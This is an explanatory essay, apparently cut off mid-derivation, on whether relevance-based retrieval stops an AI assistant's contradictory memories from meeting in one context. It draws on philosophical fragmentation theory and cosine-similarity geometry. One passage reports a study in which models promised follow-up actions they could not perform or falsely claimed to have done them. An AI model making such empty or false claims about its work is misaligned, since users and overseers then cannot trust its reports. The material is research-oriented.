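# Does relevance-based retrieval keep an AI system's conflicting memories apart?

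## How stored memories reach a language model

Long-term memory in an AI assistant is text that software keeps outside the language model and hands back to it in later conversations. The language model itself is a program that reads some text and writes a continuation. Whatever it reads when it produces one response is its *context*. Memory systems usually hold much more text than they put into any one context, so a retrieval step searches the stored statements and picks the few that look relevant to the user's latest message. (Some commercial assistants load a prepared summary instead of searching, which changes the problem.)

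People change their minds, move house and get injured, so a memory store that grows for a year will end up holding statements that cannot all be true. If retrieval tends to fetch only one of two contradictory memories, the assistant could act on one on Monday and the other on Thursday without the model ever having both in its context. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the software writes, ranks and reads memories.

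### Why a model needs a memory store

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and chatting with the model does not change them. The context is lost when a session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes the usual agent (a model that can also call tools and take actions) as stateless between tasks by construction. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions in one session that they are vegetarian and avoid dairy, then asks for dinner ideas in another. Without stored memory, the assistant may well suggest chicken.

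One way to give a language model its stored memories is to put every past chat into its context. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that contexts have grown from 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Models have also got better at reading long contexts. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models answered direct questions about contexts of up to 100,000 tokens with about 98% accuracy. Losing track of facts in long texts is therefore much less of a worry than it used to be, at least when someone asks for the fact directly.

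A separate store is still useful for two reasons. A large context holds nothing between sessions unless software saves the history, and reading the whole history costs money on every request. In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of answering questions about transcripts of about 35,000 tokens, using the same small model for both. Answering from passages found by search instead of the full transcript cut the cost per test episode from $0.16 to $0.03, but lowered accuracy from 41% to 33%. A year of daily chats would be far longer than those transcripts, so reading it in full would cost more.

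A *memory store* is a collection of statements that software keeps outside the model between sessions. The statements that matter here are *commitments*, which the system will treat as true or binding. A commitment may be a fact about the user, an instruction, or the assistant's own earlier judgement or promise. This meaning is wider than the everyday one. For example, "the user is vegetarian" is a commitment because the assistant will plan dinners based on it, even though it hasn't promised anyone anything.

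### From a chat to the store and back

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces memory systems to three operations: summarising a conversation, storing the summary and retrieving from the store. For example, a user might tell an assistant in March, in the middle of a long question about shoes, that they have started training for an October marathon.

The software first turns the chat into records worth keeping. In the system that Chhikara and colleagues built, a language model writes short candidate facts based on the latest pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation. For example, several hundred words about shoes might become "The user is training for a marathon in October". Other designs save raw chunks of the chat, or let a model keep notes in files. Extracting facts saves space but loses detail. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,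 2024) found that compressing chats into separate user facts lowered accuracy overall, although it helped with questions that drew on several sessions.

Next, an embedding model converts the statement into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The system saves the statement with its embedding. Many systems also compare the new statement with older ones at this point, and some then edit or delete the older ones.

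The software does nothing more until a query arrives. When the user asks in July for a workout for the coming week, the software converts that message into an embedding as well. It then scores the stored memories against the query, usually by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction. Some systems also use other signals. The Mem0 system used cosine similarity alone in its earlier version and now combines it with matches on keywords and on named people, places and things.

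*Top-k retrieval* then passes only the k highest-scoring memories to the model, where k is a number the developer picks. The software pastes those k statements into the context beside the user's message, and the model reads all of it and answers. If k is 10, the memory in eleventh place has no influence on the reply.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) contains a formula for this arrangement, which in simplified form reads:

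reply = f(current input ⊕ retrieve(M, q))

Here f is the model with its fixed weights, M the memory store, q the query, and ⊕ the joining of two pieces of text. M appears only inside the retrieval term, so the model has no access to the rest of the store while answering. It can detect a contradiction between two memories at that point only if both are retrieved.

### Four memories about running

By the summer, the store of this hypothetical user contains four relevant statements.

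| Memory | Month | Stored statement | Whose commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | March | The user is training for a marathon in October. | Fact about the user |
| M2 | June | The user has given up running. | Fact about the user |
| M3 | June | The user has a badly sprained ankle. | Fact about the user |
| M4 | April | The assistant agreed to send a long-run plan every Sunday. | Assistant's promise |

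M1 and M2 are in *same-attribute conflict* because they give incompatible values for one attribute, whether the user is a runner in training. M3 does not mention running, but it undercuts M1 and M4 because people with badly sprained ankles should not do long runs. This is a *cross-attribute conflict*, in which a change in one attribute (the ankle) makes a memory about another (the training) false.

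*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms co-referential and propagated conflict. In its cross-attribute example, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that recommends biking to work the following week has missed that the injury rules it out.

Cross-attribute conflicts are also less clear-cut. A sprained ankle in June may not rule out a marathon in October. Jung and colleagues distinguish cases where a known rule supplies the new value from cases where the old answer has become unreliable and nothing replaces it. M3 makes M1 unreliable without replacing it, so the system should ask the user about October rather than delete M1.

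Conflicts also differ in how openly the user flagged them. Chao and colleagues call a conflict explicit when a later message negates the earlier statement, corrects it or marks it as out of date, with wording such as "I no longer", and implicit otherwise. M2 comes close to an explicit correction of M1, and would be one if the user also said that the marathon is off. M3 does not correct anything. Same-attribute conflicts can be implicit too. In another example from Chao and colleagues, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland without mentioning leaving Seattle.

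Extraction can blur this distinction. Garg and colleagues warn that a summary may shorten "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". Similarly, extraction may reduce "I've given up running, so forget the marathon" to "The user has given up running". The user's correction named the marathon, but the store would then hold the earlier statement about the marathon and the new one about running with no link between them.

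Some pairs of memories only look contradictory. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Both preferences are true, so a system that discarded either would be wrong. Such pairs appear to conflict if extraction drops the conditions and leaves only "prefers coffee" and "prefers milk". *MemConflict* also tests cases where the newer statement is wrong, such as a stray mention of a different birthplace. A rule of always accepting the latest statement would resolve M1 and M2 but fail in these cases.

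M4 also requires something to make the assistant run on Sundays, since otherwise it cannot send anything then. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a promise empty when nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out. They gave four small open-weight models follow-up requests with no tools and no description of the models' own limits. In 45.9% of responses, the models promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. The frontier model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%.

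Suppose the assistant in the example has a scheduler. On the last Sunday in June, it starts a task such as "write this week's long-run plan", and that text becomes the query. M1 and M4 are clearly on topic, but M3 is about an ankle and may not be retrieved. The user isn't there to mention the injury, so without M3 the assistant will send an injured person a plan for a two-hour run.

### The separation hypothesis in three measurable parts

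The *separation hypothesis* is the claim that retrieval rarely brings contradictory commitments into one context, so that the system never confronts their inconsistency. For any given pair, confrontation requires a yes to each of three questions:

1. Do both statements survive in the store?
2. If so, do both arrive in the same context? (This is *co-retrieval*.)
3. If so, does the model notice the clash?

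Write S for survival, R for co-retrieval and N for noticing. Then

P(confrontation) = P(S) × P(R given S) × P(N given R and S)

Garg and colleagues grade memory systems through a similar chain of conditional checks. For each memory that a question needs, they check whether it is in the store, whether its critical details survived, whether it ranked in the top k and whether the model used it properly. The product above applies that idea to pairs.

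Suppose, for illustration, that two conflicting statements both stay in memory 80% of the time. Suppose also that, when they do, retrieval fetches both for 30% of the queries where the conflict matters, and that the model detects the conflict in half of those cases. The chance that it detects the conflict when replying to such a query is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12, or about one in eight.

A low product does not by itself support the hypothesis, because only the middle factor measures separation. P(S) may be low because the system correctly deleted M1 when M2 came in, or because it lost M1 by accident, which is worse. In either case, no contradiction is left to confront. If P(N given R and S) is low, the model had both statements in its context and carried on regardless, which is nearly the opposite of what the hypothesis claims. The middle factor should also be calculated only over relevant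 questions, because a question about hotels in Lisbon will fetch neither M1 nor M3, and that should not count as avoiding a conflict.

Even a low chance of confrontation per reply adds up over many replies. With the same invented numbers, a pair that survives in the store has a 15% chance of confrontation per reply. Over ten independent replies, the chance of at least one confrontation would be about 80%, or 64% after allowing for pairs that do not survive. But real queries are not independent, because similar questions fetch similar memories. Retrieval could miss M3 on ten Sunday tasks in a row if their wording is nearly the same. For the hypothesis to hold over months of use, a low co-retrieval rate is not enough, and the misses have to be systematic in this way.

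### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the available measurements concern facts about users. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing benchmarks for long-term memory did not test whether a system could recall information that the assistant had provided. Only one of the seven question types in their own benchmark targets what the assistant said, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports that 56 of the 500 questions are of that type. Those questions ask the system to recall an earlier statement from a single session, but they don't require it to work out whether a promise still makes sense after the user's circumstances have changed.

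According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company's older software also often ignored statements by the agent itself, such as a confirmation that it had booked a flight. After the company changed this, its score on the assistant questions in LongMemEval rose from 46.4 to 98.2. Under the old version, M4 might never have been stored, which would make P(S) zero for every conflict involving it.

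Coverage is improving. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats the assistant's own statements, recommendations and commitments as a separate category when comparing benchmarks. *DyadMem* (2026) covers advice the agent gave, standing instructions from the user and judgement rules the agent formed from experience. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents maintain commitments. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that existing evaluations overwhelmingly ask explicit questions about the past. M3 matters most on a Sunday when the user doesn't ask about ankles.

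Natural examples of promises like M4 are hard to find. Tang and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests that called for later action, but no candidate passed their review, and they wrote 153 of their 293 test requests by hand. People in those conversations wanted text immediately. As a result, the evidence on co-retrieval mostly concerns pairs like M1 and M2 or M1 and M3, and applying it to the assistant's own promises is an extrapolation.

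## Inconsistent beliefs that are never used together: the philosophical account

Philosophers applied something like the separation hypothesis to people long before language models had memory stores. Their theory, called *fragmentation*, holds that a person's beliefs fall into overlapping groups, that a given situation activates only some of them, and that beliefs in different groups can contradict each other for years without the person noticing. Defenders and critics have argued about why a sensible agent would tolerate this, how much harm it does, and whether "fragments" explain anything. Some of those arguments work better for memory stores than for people.

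### Nassau Street and the railway

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), took the main example from a mistake of his own about Princeton. Lewis had believed that:

1. Nassau Street ran roughly east-west.
2. The nearby railway ran roughly north-south.
3. The street and the railway were roughly parallel.

"Roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. Even with that leeway, the three beliefs cannot all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railway within 20 degrees of north-south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

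On Lewis's account, the first belief belonged to one fragment, the second to another, and the third to both. Each fragment was consistent. Different situations called up different fragments, and the three beliefs never came up together. When Lewis put them together, he immediately revised them and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

This matters to logicians because, in classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Someone who held contradictory beliefs about streets, and believed everything that followed from them, would have to believe that Princeton is in France. Lewis was arguing against logicians who wanted to block this by weakening logic so that premises could support only conclusions relevant to them. He was inclined to keep classical logic within each fragment and forbid reasoning from a mixture of fragments. A statement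 then counts as true according to a body of information if at least one fragment supports it, so two statements can each count as true when their conjunction does not.

Belnap, one of the logicians Lewis was answering, had written about containing inconsistencies in the data bank of a question-answering computer. Lewis noted that Belnap stopped short of suggesting that people and the computer might solve the problem in the same way. Lewis's own account covers both, since it applies to any body of information, such as a belief system, a data bank or an encyclopedia, if something about its storage or use keeps it from appearing all at once. Top-k retrieval would keep an AI system's memories from appearing all at once, so the account would cover them too.

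The example also shows that measuring conflicts by pairs can miss some, since no two of the three Princeton beliefs contradict each other. Similarly, an assistant might store that the user can spend at most £500 on a trip, that the user has decided to fly, and that the flights cost £600. Software that compared every pair of memories would find no conflict. The system could even retrieve each pair together on different days, giving a perfect co-retrieval rate for pairs, without the model ever having all three memories in one context.

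### Why a sensible agent might tolerate contradictions

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that agents with large memories have to accept some undetected inconsistency. He starts from the distinction between short-term memory, which psychologists at the time thought could hold about six items, and long-term memory, which holds everything else a person believes. Beliefs in long-term memory are more or less inert. They can't influence a decision or be compared with anything until the person recalls them.

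In one of Cherniak's examples, a man called Smith holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame. But he has filed the first belief under ways of igniting things and the second under ways of lighting things up, and because he is looking for a light, he recalls only the second. Similarly, for at least a decade before the discovery of penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacterial growth. They seem to have filed the moulds under laboratory contamination, and it did not occur to them that a mould might release something antibacterial. Both examples are missed inferences rather than contradictions, but filing beliefs this way would hide contradictions too.

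An agent could try to avoid this by checking all its beliefs for consistency. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak calculated how hard that would be with a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false, or 2ⁿ lines for n independent statements. He imagined an ideal computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe, it could not finish the table for 138 statements.

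The arithmetic is right. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. The 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines for 138 statements would take about 37 billion years, whereas 137 statements would take about 18 billion and just fit. (Protons are actually about 1.7 times wider than that, which lowers the limit by one statement.)

However, this is a worst case. Truth tables are a very slow way to look for contradictions, and many of the conflicts an assistant meets involve only two statements. A set of 138 statements has only 9,453 pairs. The calculation shows that truth tables cannot guarantee complete consistency for even a modest set of beliefs, but it does not excuse an assistant for missing a simple conflict, such as one involving a sprained ankle.

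Cherniak also argues that, to act sensibly, an agent has to recall the beliefs that bear on its decision. It has no time to search all its beliefs, and searching a random part of them would usually be useless, so it should file beliefs by subject and search the files that look relevant. Cherniak's summary is that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality," because contradictions between files tend to go unnoticed.

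The argument doesn't justify every filing system. An agent with too many small files would miss so many connections that its beliefs would break into unrelated pieces, and one with a few large sealed files would resemble a split personality. An agent could also have a sensible number of files but put the wrong beliefs in them. Cherniak remarks that which beliefs belong together usually depends on what the agent wants to do, but inconsistent beliefs are always relevant to each other, whatever its goals. This is awkward for relevance-based retrieval because top-k retrieval, at least in its basic form, scores each memory against the query and not against other memories.

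The argument depends on search being slow relative to the size of the memory, which isn't the case for many AI memory stores. Five hundred memories of 20 tokens each come to 10,000 tokens, a twentieth of a 200,000-token context. Cherniak allowed that a creature with a small enough memory and a fast enough search could look through everything, and that its problems would be fundamentally unlike ours. A developer who gives the model only ten of those 500 memories is saving money or avoiding clutter, and could include them all. The argument is stronger for a store built from years of chats and documents.

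In 2008, Andy Egan offered a different defence, based on unreliable perception. People immediately form beliefs from what they see, and some of those beliefs are wrong. Egan suggested that creatures that form beliefs this way may need fragmentation in practice, presumably because it stops a mistake from spreading through everything they believe. Memory systems have a similar weakness, since a model may extract a false statement from a chat and store it at once. If an assistant wrongly records that its user is vegan, the error does less damage when only questions about food retrieve it.

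Large belief sets are likely to contain errors. Someone who adds "at least some of my beliefs are false" to their other beliefs makes the whole set inconsistent, which philosophers call the preface paradox. Cherniak thinks adding this belief is quite reasonable if the set is large, but silly if it has only one or two members. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues instead that the rational beliefs in such a case are not inconsistent. On either view, it would be sensible for an assistant to keep in mind that some of its memories are out of date.

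### From access tables to retrieval functions

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) give a more exact account of fragmentation. Their simplest example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If they ask who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't remember. If we say that Jack believes she lives there, we should expect him to be able to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we should expect him to be able to answer neither.

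Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an *access table*. Each row has a circumstance on the left, such as hearing a name and having to supply the apartment, and on the right the information available to Jack in that circumstance. The published abstract of *Fragmentation and Information Access* calls the table a function from purposes to batches of information. In symbols:

A: circumstances → information

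The access table can also represent contradictory beliefs. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but who helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. "She is confused about the beard" is true but doesn't predict much, because it would also be true of a witness who picked beardless men and described bearded ones. The table distinguishes the two witnesses because it records which face goes with which circumstance.

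A retrieval step has the same form. For a memory store M and a fixed k, it is a function

r: queries → sets of k memories from M

To get from one to the other:

1. Replace the circumstance with the query.
2. Replace the available information with the k memories that score highest for that query.
3. Replace the rule for action. Elga and Rayo expect a person to do what would satisfy their desires, given the information in the current row. A language model writes a reply based on its instructions and the memories in its context.

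Here is part of such a table for the runner in the earlier example, with k set to 2. The retrieved pairs are invented for illustration.

| Query | Memories retrieved | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Write this week's long-run plan | Training for a marathon; promised a weekly plan | A two-hour run |
| What should I do about this swelling? | Sprained ankle; has given up running | Rest and ice |
| Should I sell my running shoes? | Training for a marathon; has given up running | Depends on whether the model notices the conflict |

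With the first two queries, the assistant behaves like the witness, treating the user as a healthy runner in one conversation and an injured one in the other.

The third query shows where the likeness ends. Lewis's fragments are each consistent, and the rows that Elga and Rayo favour consist of probability functions, which cannot treat a contradiction as certain. A retrieved set, however, can contain two contradictory statements. So the retrieval function always has the form of an access table, but it produces fragmentation in Lewis's sense only if it keeps contradictory memories apart, and we cannot tell from its form whether it does.

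The table's rows are also much finer for a retrieval system, because rewording a question can change which memories the system retrieves. "Plan my Sunday run" and "plan my Sunday exercise" may fetch different ones. Elga and Rayo want circumstances broad enough to describe someone's behaviour reasonably systematically, because otherwise the table is just a long list. A useful description of a retrieval system would therefore have to group queries by the memories they tend to fetch.

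Besides the k memories, the model has the current conversation and whatever it learned in training. An agent that can call a search tool may also query the store several times before replying, much as Jack mutters his neighbours' names until one fits. Adding memories to the store can remove information from a row. If a new statement about marathon shoes enters the top k, it pushes out whatever was in last place, so the assistant may lose access to the ankle injury.

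Whether an assistant believes something it has stored depends on the test for belief. Elga and Rayo quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds in *Inquiry* (1984) that an agent believes a proposition if any one of its belief states entails it. By that test, the assistant believes the statement about the ankle injury if some query would retrieve it. Elga and Rayo themselves would ascribe a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people expect from someone who has it, so an assistant that remembers an injury only when asked about swelling probably doesn't qualify. This is one reason to talk about stored commitments instead of beliefs, since the statement is stored whichever test is right.

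### What selects the fragment?

Norby's *Against fragmentation* (2014) is the most direct attack on the theory. It describes a man called Magellan whose beliefs about the streets of his town are inconsistent in much the same way as Lewis's. A fragmentation theorist explains Magellan's behaviour by saying that he acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. Norby argues that calling a fragment active just means that the beliefs in it are guiding behaviour. The explanation then amounts to saying that Magellan acts as if a belief is true when he is disposed to act as if it is true.

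The theorist could specify the actual conditions under which people recall each belief. Psychologists know some of them, such as how recently and how often a person has retrieved a memory, and whether their surroundings contain a cue for it. Norby replies that these conditions would then provide the whole explanation, and fragments would add nothing to it.

The conditions also apply to individual memories. A person might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even though one memory system stores both with no partition between them.

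Elga and Rayo accept that their table doesn't identify a mechanism. They compare it with ordinary decision theory, which assigns people degrees of belief without explaining how the brain produces them, and they argue that a table with sensibly broad rows still picks out real patterns in behaviour. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the table is worthless, but it doesn't explain why the rows contain what they do.

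Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, instead propose a mechanism. On their account, fragments are real data structures with headings, and the heading is usually the place where a person acquired the information. Someone who learns in a café that warblers pass through New York in May stores this under the café, unless they care enough about warblers to start a separate file. A later search starts with the fragment that is already active, which normally depends on where the person is. It then tries a heading that matches the question, then headings for other things the person has noticed, with recently used fragments first, and finally the largest fragment. They present this as a hypothesis in a young field, but it answers the complaint about triviality because it can be wrong.

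That complaint is easier to answer for an AI memory system, because the rule for selecting memories is in the code. Anyone with access can run a query and record the score of every memory before the model responds. But the other half of Norby's argument fits such systems fairly well, since "fragment" explains nothing further once we have the scores. Ordinary top-k retrieval has no compartments, so one query can retrieve the marathon memory with the promise, and the next can retrieve it with the memory that contradicts it. Whether two memories are separated depends on the queries, so any figure for separation needs to specify the set of queries used.

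Wolfgang Schwarz raised another difficulty in a 2004 blog post. A bad chess player knows the rules, can see the board, and uses both in deciding, but still picks the worse move. Fragmentation implies that the compartment the player used to decide was missing the rules or the position, or had one of them wrong, which seems false. In a 2026 post, Schwarz calls fragmentation models more promising than an alternative that assigns probabilities to impossible situations, but still a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from an account on which the limits lie in how a thinker processes representations. In a memory system, this is the difference between failing to retrieve both conflicting memories and failing to notice that they conflict, and raising k helps only with retrieval.

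### What people do when an earlier belief comes back

If fragmentation is right, people should notice a contradiction more often when something brings both beliefs to mind. Cherniak cites the psychologist W. J. McGuire, who found in work published in 1960 that asking people to state their beliefs about logically related propositions made those beliefs more consistent, without anyone pointing out the contradictions or arguing with them. McGuire called this the Socratic effect.

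Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a less encouraging experiment, which Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the next message withdrew this. After a ten-minute distraction, participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Among those who had seen the correction, 90% still referred to the paint or gas, and on average 4.9 inferences out of ten were consistent with the withdrawn report. Yet when asked directly, over 90% of those who had received the correction right after the original report could recall it.

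Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that participants stored the report and the correction in different fragments, and that questions about causes called up the report while questions about corrections called up the correction. Participants may instead have had both in mind and mentioned the paint because they had no other explanation for the fire. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves point out that the correction didn't offer one. A questionnaire can't show whether someone failed to recall a correction or recalled it and still relied on the report, but a log of an AI system's context can show which of these happened in the system.

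Another experiment they discuss, by Hupbach and colleagues in 2008, manipulated the reminder directly. Participants memorised twenty everyday objects, then later a second, unrelated set. Before the second set, one group had to say what they remembered of the first session and then returned to the same room. The other group got no reminder and worked in a different room with a different experimenter. When the reminded group later tried to list the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. The other group made significantly fewer mistakes, which were equally common in both directions.

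So recalling an old memory seems to open it to revision. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about noticing conflicts, because the two sets did not contradict each other, and the room and experimenter changed along with the reminder. The revision was also an error, since the reminder led participants to mix sets they should have kept apart. An AI system that rewrites memories after retrieving them could make the same kind of mistake with two preferences that hold at different times of day.

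Keeping information apart can even be useful. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report a study by Vul and Pashler in which people guessed quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports in the United States, and then guessed again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially when the second came three weeks later. If people used everything they knew each time, the second guess should have added little but noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people drew on different information for each guess, so the errors partly cancelled out.

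Together, these experiments make it plausible that recall affects whether people revise a belief, but they do not establish that people detect a conflict *only* when they recall the earlier information.

### Losing 30p whatever happens

Is it harmless to keep contradictory commitments apart? Suppose the assistant can place small bets, and someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if its user runs the October marathon. The store contains both the marathon memory and the ankle memory throughout. In a conversation about training, the assistant retrieves the marathon memory, puts the probability that the user will run at 0.7, and buys the ticket for £0.65, expecting to gain £0.05. In a conversation about swelling, it retrieves the ankle memory, puts the probability at 0.3, and sells the same ticket for £0.35, again expecting to gain £0.05.

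| | User runs | User doesn't run |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket for £0.65 | +£0.35 | −£0.65 |
| Sell the ticket for £0.35 | −£0.65 | +£0.35 |
| Total | −£0.30 | −£0.30 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. More generally, if the agent's probability is p in one context and a lower q in the other, a trader can sell the agent a ticket at just under p, buy it back at just over q, and keep nearly p − q. In this example, the trader keeps almost £0.40 per ticket.

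Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent one state of mind as a family of probability functions, one for each condition in which the agent makes a choice, and then apply the rule of maximising expected utility. Each of the two trades is the right choice relative to its own function, and the rule does not require the agent to compare them. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, lists the rational evaluation of fragmented believers among the questions that still need work, and these trades illustrate why.

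The trader needs quite a lot, though. They have to know roughly what different probabilities the assistant gives in different contexts. They must be able to create both contexts, for example by mentioning training in one message and swelling in another, before anyone knows whether the user ran and before the software updates the store. The assistant must also be willing to accept any bet that looks favourable, at prices the trader sets.

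Remembering the first trade isn't enough to stop the assistant from making the second. If it thinks the ticket is worth £0.30, selling it for £0.35 looks sensible even if it knows it paid £0.65, because that money is already spent. To avoid the second trade, it needs the grounds for both the 0.7 and the 0.3 at the same time, so that it can settle on one probability. If retrieval fetched a record of several such losses, the assistant might become suspicious.

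A perfectly rational agent can also buy at £0.65 and sell at £0.35, for example if the user sprains the ankle between the two trades. The agent then loses £0.30 for certain because it learned something, which a trader could not have counted on in advance. The fragmented assistant learns nothing between the trades, and its price changes only because the trader changes the subject. The trader can therefore plan the loss before the first trade, run the trades in either order, and repeat them the next day.

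The guaranteed loss depends on a trader with inside knowledge of the assistant, and no such trader exists if nobody can choose the contexts or quote two prices. In an ordinary market with a single price of £0.50, the assistant would buy at that price in one context and sell at the same price in the other, losing only the fees.

An assistant with conflicting memories can lose money even if no trader sets out to exploit it. It might spend £65 on a race entry after a query about training, then resell it for £35 after a query about swelling. Whether this happens depends on which queries come up and what actions the assistant can take in response. An injured user who receives a two-hour running plan has a worse problem than losing 30p, and this can happen if the assistant acts just once on the wrong memory.

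### Does memory make an agent more coherent?

On one view, a persistent memory should push an agent towards coherence because it lets the agent compare what it thought at different times. Cherniak supports a general version of this view. Long-term memory accumulates inconsistencies, and the agent can remove them only in what it has currently recalled. The recalled part must therefore meet a higher standard than the rest, or the agent's beliefs would degrade until it no longer counted as having any. Cherniak extends this conclusion to any creature, human or not, with a similar two-part memory.

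The opposing view is that a large memory mostly preserves inconsistencies. Leiser (2001), in *Scattered naive theories*, argues that no process in human long-term memory reconciles its inconsistent parts. This happens in working memory, which is tiny, so people end up with small groups of beliefs that are coherent within themselves but don't fit together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum likewise hold that people normally update one fragment at a time. In their account, even noticing a contradiction may not remove it, because a person can relieve the discomfort by moving one of the beliefs to another fragment.

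These authors were all theorising about people, and AI systems differ from people on the points where the authors disagree. Leiser's argument relies on working memory being tiny. An AI system may have a context of 200,000 tokens, but a retrieval step that passes on only ten memories creates much the same bottleneck. Leiser also assumes that no process tidies long-term memory. Developers can add one, by comparing new memories with old ones as they arrive or by rewriting the store in the background. For a store with neither, the pessimistic view looks closer to the truth.

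The optimistic view also depends on the agent saving its resolution of a conflict. When Lewis noticed the problem with Nassau Street, his old beliefs changed immediately. When a language model detects a conflict between two retrieved memories, only the text of that reply changes. Retrieval copies memories into the context and leaves the originals in the store, so unless the software writes the resolution back, the next query can fetch either old statement without the other.

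## Embedding similarity: which memories are retrieved together

The software's method of ranking memories affects how likely a query is to retrieve only one side of a conflict. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of agent memory, describes top-k retrieval by cosine similarity as the dominant method.

Memories with similar embeddings tend to score well on the same queries, so similarity search should usually retrieve same-attribute conflicts together and often separate cross-attribute ones. The evidence for same-attribute conflicts is fairly good, at least when the two memories share most of their wording, but the prediction for cross-attribute conflicts rests mainly on the geometry of embeddings.

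### Scoring memories and picking the top k

The usual design is a bi-encoder. As Wikum, Mishra and colleagues explain in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), the stored embeddings form a frozen index, which the software computes before any query arrives, and a query encoder embeds each new query. For a query q and a memory m with d numbers each, the cosine similarity is

cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q_d m_d) / (|q| |m|)

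where |q| and |m| are the lengths of the two embeddings. Most current models scale every embedding to length 1, so the score is just the sum of products on top.

Because the index is frozen, a memory's embedding can't depend on the query. The software embedded the memory of the sprained ankle (M3) in June, before anyone asked for a running plan. The embedding therefore reflects only what the embedding model learned in training about sprained ankles in general, not that the injury matters to running plans in particular.

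Top-k retrieval also has no fixed cut-off score. The cut-off is the score of the k-th best memory, which depends on what else is in the store. If a user has mentioned running three times, a memory scoring 0.63 will easily make the top ten. If they have mentioned it forty times, the tenth-best memory might score 0.65, and the same memory would not be retrieved. The examples below use 0.5 as a stand-in for the cut-off.

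### What the similarity of two memories implies

Suppose the embeddings of memories a and b and query q all have length 1. If a and b have cosine ρ with each other, and q has cosine s with a, what is q's cosine with b?

1. Split b into a part that points along a and a remainder: b = ρa + √(1−ρ²) u, where u has length 1 and is at right angles to a.
2. Split q in the same way: q = sa + √(1−s²) v, where v also has length 1 and is at right angles to a.
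3. Multiply the two together. The products of a with u and with v are zero, which leaves

cos(q, b) = ρs + √(1−ρ²) √(1−s²) t

where t is the cosine between u and v. The term ρs is the similarity that b inherits from a. The other term depends on whether the query resembles b in some way that a does not.

Since t lies between −1 and 1, the score of b must lie between two limits. Writing θ for the angle between two embeddings, they are

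cos(θ_qa + θ_ab) ≤ cos(q, b) ≤ cos(θ_qa − θ_ab)

Schubert (2021) derived the same limits in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* to let search software skip vectors that cannot be close enough to the query. These limits are the tightest that follow from s and ρ alone.

Here are two illustrations, both with s = 0.7 and a cut-off of 0.5. The similarities are invented.

| Pair | ρ | Score of the other memory if t = 0 | Possible range | Gets in when |
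|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (marathon) and M2 (given up running) | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.32 to 0.94 | t is above −0.42 |
| M1 (marathon) and M3 (sprained ankle) | 0.3 | 0.21 | −0.47 to 0.89 | t is above 0.43 |

In both rows, the query has already retrieved M1. It also retrieves M2 unless it points well away from what is distinctive about M2, but it retrieves M3 only if it points well towards what is distinctive about M3.

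The ranges are wide, so we can conclude very little from the limits alone. But if u and v pointed in random directions, t would be within 0.1 of zero more than 99% of the time for embeddings of 768 numbers. M2 would then almost always be retrieved, and M3 almost never would be. When t is zero, the break-even point is ρ = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

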